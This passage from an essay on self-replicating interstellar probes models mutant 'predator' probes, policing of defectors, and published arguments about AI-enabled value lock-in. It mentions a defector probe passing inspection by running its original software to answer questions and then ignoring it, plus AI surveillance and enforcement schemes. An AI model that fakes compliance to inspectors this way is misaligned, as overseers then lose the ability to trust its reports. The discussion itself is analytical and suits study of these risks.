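Forgan's predators can live only on other probes. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* argues that this is unrealistic, because a mutated probe could probably still mine. In this model, a predator appears when a mutation damages a probe's ability to recognise other probes as its own kind, so that it treats them as material. With *x* faithful probes and *y* predators, and the values used in the paper's main example, the equations are

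d*x*/d*t* = *x* − 0.5*xy* − 0.01*x*

d*y*/d*t* = 0.1*xy* + 0.75*y* + 0.01*x*.

The term 0.01*x* represents faithful probes that mutate into predators, and 0.75*y* is the predators' growth from mining, after deaths. Every term in the second equation is positive, so the number of predators always rises, even from a single mutation. Once *y* passes 1.98, faithful probes disappear faster than they reproduce, and they die out. The predators then spread about as fast as the original probes would have without mutations.

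The result is so severe partly because the model ignores distance. Each predator destroys prey in proportion to the total number of prey, however far away they are, so a fixed number of predators can wipe out a population of any size. Real predators would first have to travel to their prey.

The paper also warns against an obvious safeguard, a program that stops a probe from gathering material when its self-recognition fails. If the designers link these two functions, one mutation is more likely to affect both and might produce predators that eat only the original probes. The populations would then cycle or settle, as Forgan's did, instead of growing exponentially. The paper recommends keeping the functions separate because it assumes the builders want as many probes as possible.

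In the model, predators that depend on faithful probes for food leave some of them alive, whereas predators that can mine replace them completely. Builders who care about the directive should therefore prefer the first outcome, which the paper treats as one to avoid. It would be better still if faithful probes could fight back.

### What policing would change

None of these models includes deliberate policing. The 2022 model allows the prey to eat some predators, but only as long as the prey lose more than they gain. Suppose instead that faithful probes destroy predators at a rate of 0.6*xy*. Leaving out new mutations, the second equation becomes

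d*y*/d*t* = (0.75 − 0.5*x*)*y*.

The predators now decline whenever *x* is above 1.5. A few predators among many faithful probes die out, but the faithful probes still die out when predators greatly outnumber them. The faithful probes therefore need to find defectors while the defectors are rare.

A defector could pass a checksum of the directive by keeping the text unchanged. If a neighbour described an imaginary moon and asked whether the defector would mine it, the defector could run the original software to find the correct answer, then ignore that software when it acts.

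A probe's conduct is harder to fake. Ellery cites estimates by the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin that a telescope in line with the exhaust might see light from an antimatter drive 100 light years away, and that radio waves from a ship braking with a magnetic sail might be detectable at 1,000 light years. X-rays from a fusion engine would be detectable only about one light year away. If a probe's engines were detectable from neighbouring systems, its neighbours could count its launches and notice if it built too many offspring or left before it could have finished its survey. But they couldn't tell whether the ground it dug up had contained life.

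To tell whether a probe has defected, an inspector would have to visit, examine the site and read the probe's memory with its own instruments. Even a good inspector could condemn many faithful probes if it acted alone. Suppose 100 of 100 billion probes are defectors, and an inspection wrongly condemns one faithful probe in a million. Inspecting every probe would catch the 100 defectors and condemn about 100,000 faithful probes. If a second, equally accurate inspector had to agree, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the expected number of faithful probes condemned would fall to 0.1. But two inspectors with the same software may make the same mistakes.

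Policing also gives every probe the ability to attack other probes, and a fault in recognition could turn a police probe into a predator. Milder penalties reduce this danger. Neighbours could refuse to relay a suspect's messages or share metal with it, and could settle the empty stars around it first. These penalties would not stop a defector that can supply itself and already has somewhere to go.

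### A defector with a head start

Whether the police arrive in time depends mainly on how long the defector takes to reproduce. Suppose a neighbour 10 light years away sees the first sign of trouble and sends a ship at 0.9 of light speed. The light takes 10 years to arrive and the ship takes about 11, so the police arrive after about 21 years. If the defector needs 1,000 years to build its first offspring, as Freitas's probe would, even a ship from 400 light years away could arrive in time. If it needs only 20 years, help has to come from within about nine light years.

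Once a defector's offspring leave, the police probes face the problem that Wiley described for predators. They travel no faster than their targets, and the targets scatter. If the police arrive at the next star 20 years behind a defector that takes ten years to reproduce, its offspring will already have left in several directions. To follow them all, the police would have to reproduce too, and each new police probe could also defect.

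Containment also depends on the direction of escape. If a defector heads inward, a warning sent at light speed can overtake it and give the faithful probes at its destination time to prepare. If it heads outward from the wave front, there are no faithful probes ahead to warn, so even when the chase formula predicts that a message will catch the defector, the defector may be the only probe that receives it.

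### Attack and defence between stars

Police that reach a defector still have to overcome it. Hanson assumed that settled colonies could defend themselves with few resources. If he is right, a defector can protect its star just as a faithful probe can. The police could then do little more than occupy the surrounding stars and prevent the defector's offspring from settling there.

Attack could also turn out to take fewer resources than defense. A one-kilogram projectile at 0.9 of light speed carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, and an attacker can predict where a factory on a moon will be. The factory's best protection might be to spread its machinery over several moons, which takes time and material. Destroying the factory from a distance would gain little for a predator that wants metal and working computers, but it would be enough for police probes, which only need the factory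 to stop working.

If attacking took few resources, faithful probes would also be dangerous to one another. Ellery argues that civilisations that know nothing about each other and don't expect repeated dealings face a prisoner's dilemma, in which the safest choice is to destroy the other. Probes in neighbouring systems are in a better position, because two probes ten light years apart could exchange 50 questions and answers in a thousand years.

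A shared goal also makes a first strike less attractive. Suppose a probe can either destroy its neighbour now or wait, and a defecting neighbour will destroy it if it waits. Let *q* be the chance that the neighbour is a defector. A probe that cares only about its own survival does better to strike whenever *q* is above zero. A probe that wants as many faithful probes as possible to survive should strike only if *q* is above one half, because striking leaves one faithful probe, itself, while waiting leaves an expected 2(1 − *q*). This assumes that a faithful neighbour won't strike first out of the same suspicion.

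Some directives would forbid the strike itself. If the defector's factory stands on a moon with microbes under the ice, a projectile that destroys the factory might also kill the microbes. A probe absolutely forbidden to harm living worlds would have to send a ship to disable the excavators one by one, and the defector could keep digging until the ship arrived.

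## What do arguments for permanent lock-in assume about fidelity?

If the builders could prevent or contain all these failures, their choice of directive would determine what happens in the galaxy for as long as the probes lasted. Some researchers think advanced AI could give people that kind of control over the far future. They write mostly about governments and institutions and mention probes only in passing, so the implications for a scattered population have to be inferred. Their evidence consists of philosophical arguments, historical comparisons and their own probability estimates.

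### The thesis

The most detailed case is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With such AI, they argue, people could store detailed values without losing any information and build institutions that would pursue those values until something external stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

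Forethought claims that permanent lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and accepts that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could never change. It is fairly confident that the values could be stored and disruption resisted, but it can't rule out every way in which an AI's values might drift. It is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, where a civilisation could keep its values by stagnating completely. It gives at least a 20% chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and considers this more likely than not if aliens don't interfere.

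Forethought defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose the builders are equally likely to choose any of a hundred directives, and whichever they launch has a 90% chance of still governing the probes in a million years. The launch is a lock-in event on this definition even though one mission in ten fails, so lock-in doesn't require perfect fidelity.

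Ord defined lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids this wording because whether a change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it. Its own definition is based on how likely the change is. A faithful probe, for example, may have all the tools it needs to rewrite its directive and still never do so.

The definition also covers futures with no common directive. In one of Forethought's examples, independent groups send colonists in different directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them again. Forethought uses a narrower term, global value lock-in, for cases where all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

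### An institution that nobody can leave

Forethought argues that an institution could survive its opponents, assuming the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and tries to keep power for as long as possible. In the extreme case, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. Forethought thinks much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving to settle space without permission.

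People who left could build their own civilisation and eventually threaten the institution. According to Forethought, this danger would probably pass once the institution had sent out its own colonists and controlled every resource within reach. But sending out colonists protects the institution only if they stay loyal to it.

A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems and stay in contact. A civilisation spread across the galaxy could not stay in contact, but Forethought calls this "perfectly consistent with lock-in" because, if each expedition has stable values, "each separate instantiation could stay true to the original". On this view, the problems caused by great distances and times are "solvable with enough error correction". If two branches met after a long separation, they could settle their differences with algorithms that their common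 founders had fixed in advance.

An expedition with stable values will stay true to the original almost by definition. The difficulty is making the values stable, which error correction alone can't do. They also have to be stable in every expedition.

The algorithms can also fail to settle a disagreement even when both branches have preserved them perfectly. Forethought considers branches that share a goal but have developed different ways of pursuing it. Suppose two branches disagree about whether methane films are alive, and the algorithm requires them to adopt the ruling of whichever branch has surveyed more living worlds. The first has surveyed 100 worlds with cells and 300 with films. The second has surveyed 200 worlds with cells and none with films. The first branch counts films as alive, so it finds 400 living worlds against 200 and concludes that its own ruling should stand. The second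 doesn't count them, so it finds 200 against 100 and reaches the same conclusion about its own ruling.

### What has to hold

Six conditions must hold for one directive to be locked in across a population of probes. The table lists the support Forethought gives for each condition and how strong that support is among scattered probes.

| Condition | Forethought's support | Among scattered probes |
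|---|---|---|
| The text survives | Argues for it in detail | About as strong, since each probe can carry enough copies |
| Its meaning survives | Argues that it is more likely than not | Weaker, because each probe has to interpret new cases alone |
| Successors inherit it | Argues for it where trusted systems test new ones | Weaker, because a parent builds and tests its own offspring |
| Separated copies don't clash | Mostly assumes it, relying on algorithms fixed in advance | Much weaker, because no central authority can settle a dispute in time |
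| Faster variants don't displace faithful copies | Argues that there would be little variation, and assumes dominance | Much weaker if obeying the directive slows a probe down |
| Defectors are contained | Argues for it from surveillance and superior force | Much weaker at the wave front, where defectors can escape |

The meaning of the directive is easier to protect on one planet partly because an institution there can avoid new situations, while a probe meets one at every moon it reaches. Forethought suggests that, as a last resort, the institution could stop investigating new philosophical ideas, or halt technological progress so that it never faced a dilemma its values didn't clearly cover. If it halted progress too early, though, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

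Forethought's argument about variation also works better on a planet than on a lone probe. Even with almost no copying errors, AI systems would differ slightly because of their experiences, but on a planet their supervisors could notice a bug that was copying itself. On a lone probe, the only supervisor close enough to notice might have the same bug.

A dominant institution on a planet can settle disputes, hold back rivals and stop defectors. It can also use slow and expensive methods of making AI safe, because it can ban less careful AI that would otherwise outcompete its own. Probes lose all these advantages once they are too far apart to help one another.

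### A guard in every system

Another proposal would restore dominance separately in each star system. In Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe*, each probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI powerful enough to overrule everyone in the colony the probe founds. This nightwatchman enforces a short code: respect property rights, do nothing that could destroy the universe, and create no suffering on an astronomical scale. It also lets no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise, the colonists can live as they like.

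The code is a single directive for a whole population. Under the proposal, the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and all of the future, should be far below one. The proposal describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10^15 systems. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, the chance of failure in each system would have to be no more than 10^−17, which is ten thousand times stricter than the limit for a hundred billion probes in one galaxy.

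The nightwatchman proposal relies on backups, error correction and formally verified software to make this possible one day. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but using more designs would raise the chance that at least one was flawed. The nightwatchmen would also accept new rules from legitimate authorities, so forged amendments would be a danger here too. The proposal's writers accept that the scheme is itself a lock-in event, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code.

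### Why others expect lock-in, or doubt it

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he concedes that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of that argument. *Weak point in "most important century"* lists causes of change that technology might remove, such as ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, and natural disasters. For the claim that a digital society could then be stable for billions of years, Karnofsky cites the error-correction argument in Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021).

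Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change most likely to remain. It might end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. Even if it continued, he thinks the outcome might be predictable, because the most productive and aggressive beings would come to fill most of the galaxy. One set of values would then be fixed almost everywhere without anyone having chosen it.

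Karnofsky also points out that a society without lock-in keeps having chances to choose it, while even a few years of lock-in might be irreversible. If a society has a 1% chance per century of entering a permanent state, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 10,000 years and over 99.99% after 100,000. This is a good reason to expect a single society to become fixed in some way eventually. By the same reasoning, a thousand isolated colonies would each become fixed, but at different times and after different histories, so their permanent states need not agree.

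The philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". In his Forethought paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he writes that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas the people in power may be able to change things but never choose to. He asks instead whether an event could easily have gone differently, whether its effects would last for much of civilisation's future, and whether they would predictably change how good that future is. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century.

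MacAskill also describes how a government could start with limited control and extend it. Suppose it is very likely to stay in power for ten years and uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. Since each period is twice as long as the last, seventeen periods cover more than a million years. If the risk of failure is 1% in each period, the government has about an 84% chance of surviving them all. But this requires it to keep improving its safeguards, and builders can't easily improve the safeguards on probes that have already left.

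In MacAskill's essay, probes are mainly a way to claim territory. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, so allocating them by "finders keepers" rather than by auction could permanently change the distribution of power. This kind of lock-in requires only that owners can hold what they have, and the probes need not share a directive. The spacecraft he describes would also build radio telescopes on arrival "to receive further instructions", so their builders could send amendments, though no faster than light.

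MacAskill stresses in *What We Owe the Future* that AI could be immortal and copy itself exactly. Hanson is sceptical that values would stay stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replies that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change a lot, and that software "consistently rots". The comparison with firms is weak, because a firm replaces its staff with people who aren't copies of them. Software is a better comparison, because old programs often stop working properly when the systems around them change. The same could happen to a fixed directive that relied on newer mapping software.

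Hanson also objects that MacAskill combines two different routes to lasting values. In one, a single power takes over and prevents deviations. In the other, competition selects the values that spread best. Laws that limit competition might block the second route, but the central authority that enforced them could itself take over.

In an exchange with Karnofsky on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that lock-in would require either a government of the whole civilisation or local governments that could defend themselves very easily. Karnofsky replied that a combination of weaker factors might be enough. Defence, for example, would only have to be strong enough that rivals preferred to settle empty stars. Defence that strong could stop wars of conquest while empty stars remained, but it would not give the settlements the same values.

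### Keeping control by staying at home

Hanson doubts that AI values would be stable, but he takes the danger of a lasting world government seriously. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines one that manages economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies would be very hard to govern at a distance, and even one that escaped and kept expanding could negate the government's successes everywhere else. This risk would grow with the number of colonies, so the government might ban interstellar settlement beyond a limit it could manage.

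Hanson's *Our Likely Future Filter* compares several possible endings. In one, expeditions leave the solar system fairly freely and their descendants become so varied that cultural evolution starts again. In another, expeditions leave under permanent restrictions from Earth that keep them from challenging it or evolving on their own. This second ending is the closest to one directive governing a population of probes, and Hanson considers it "pretty unlikely" because it seems so hard to achieve. He is much more worried that a stable government on Earth will stop expeditions from leaving at all. He argues that once technological innovation had run out, such a government would need only to maintain its abilities and its hold on one planet.

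Hanson and Forethought disagree about how stable AI values could be, but both see why a power that wants to last would restrict departures. If the rulers doubted that their probes would keep following a directive, banning departures would be safer, and the future could then be locked in without any probe leaving.

### Does dispersal lead to war?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues against expansion on other grounds. According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies*, Deudney warns in his book *Dark Skies* that expansion could lead to civilisation-destroying wars between planets and to totalitarian government both on Earth and in space. Deudney counts space colonisation among the technologies whose risks outweigh their rewards, according to *Dark Skies* (2020), a Centauri Dreams review of the book. Crawford takes these risks seriously but thinks people may be able to reduce them.

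Torres, drawing on Deudney's work, set out the argument in a 2018 essay for Nautilus. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, modify their own bodies and minds, and develop different religions and political systems. In time they would no longer understand or trust one another. Each group would then arm itself for defence, and the others would see its weapons as preparation for an attack.

Torres argues that no government could keep the peace over interstellar distances. If a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light had left for the planet Gliese 581 d in 2018, news of its arrival would not have reached Earth until 2118. Threats of retaliation would also fail, because a victim might never learn which of billions of possible attackers was responsible.

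In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković agrees that colonisation would produce diversity but denies that diversity leads to war. He traces human aggression to natural selection, which he expects later forms of life to leave behind. He also thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage between stars. An attack would take huge amounts of time and resources, the defenders could destroy whatever the attacker wanted, and there would be plenty of undefended stars to take instead. Anyone who wanted to spread an ideology could do it more easily by radio than by invasion.

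Ćirković adds that Torres treats very different distances alike. He argues that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system hardly matter, and he compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those of ancient empires. That comparison looks too generous, because empires have held together with delays of only up to about three months, according to Kevin Kohler, whom the nightwatchman proposal cites. Ćirković expects much longer lifespans to help with longer delays. But he accepts that delays of millennia would bring at least some of the effects that Torres describes, and probes spread across the galaxy would face delays of that length.

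Ćirković and Torres disagree most sharply about control. Ćirković argues that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity rather than from diversity, so a power that suppressed differences to keep the peace could do more harm than the differences themselves. He adds that a single world authority might face the same moral objection. On this view, a directive that stayed the same everywhere could be a disaster even if it worked perfectly.

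Part of the dispute depends on how much damage one group can do. Torres mentions speculation that a particle accelerator might set off vacuum decay, a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. Ćirković dismisses this as pure speculation. The nightwatchman proposal cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately. If it could, strong defences around each star would not protect anyone, and a single defector could end the mission.

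Neither Torres nor Ćirković expects scattered settlements to stay alike, but both are writing about people and their descendants, who start out with different values and are free to change them. Probes built to preserve a directive would diverge more slowly, if at all.

### Three different futures

"Lock-in" can therefore refer to different futures. In one, a single directive governs every probe permanently, which requires all six conditions. In another, a locked-in plurality, groups with different directives each keep their own permanently. Each group then needs only stable values and the means to keep control of its stars. If values keep changing everywhere, there is no lock-in of values.

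Several directives can become locked in if they come from independent launches, such as those of rival nations, or if probes from a single launch drift from their original directive before lock-in. Suppose the galaxy has a thousand regions, and the probes in each have a 10% chance of coming to interpret the directive differently in the first 10,000 years. If the probes then stop redesigning themselves and protect their current software with error-correcting codes, about 900 regions will keep the original interpretation and about 100 will keep a different one. The codes preserve the altered software as reliably as the original, and strong defences protect both groups of regions.

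Now suppose the probes never stop redesigning themselves, so the 10% chance recurs every 10,000 years. After a million years, the chance that a given region has never changed its interpretation is about 0.003%. Probably no region will have kept the original interpretation throughout, and the changes will continue. Both cases had the same chance of drift in the first 10,000 years, and they differ in whether drift continued after that.

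An outcome in which the probes follow a few surviving interpretations of the directive could still count as global value lock-in by Forethought's definition, if those interpretations were a small part of what had been possible before the launch. So even a convincing argument that lock-in is likely would not show that one directive can govern the whole population.

A future in which values keep changing might also need a common rule. Karnofsky suggests that people might deliberately preserve such a future by taking measures against both lock-in and unrestrained competition. Among probes, a rule that no group may fix its values permanently would need the same fidelity as any other directive, because it would have to reach every system, keep its meaning there and restrain the groups that broke it.
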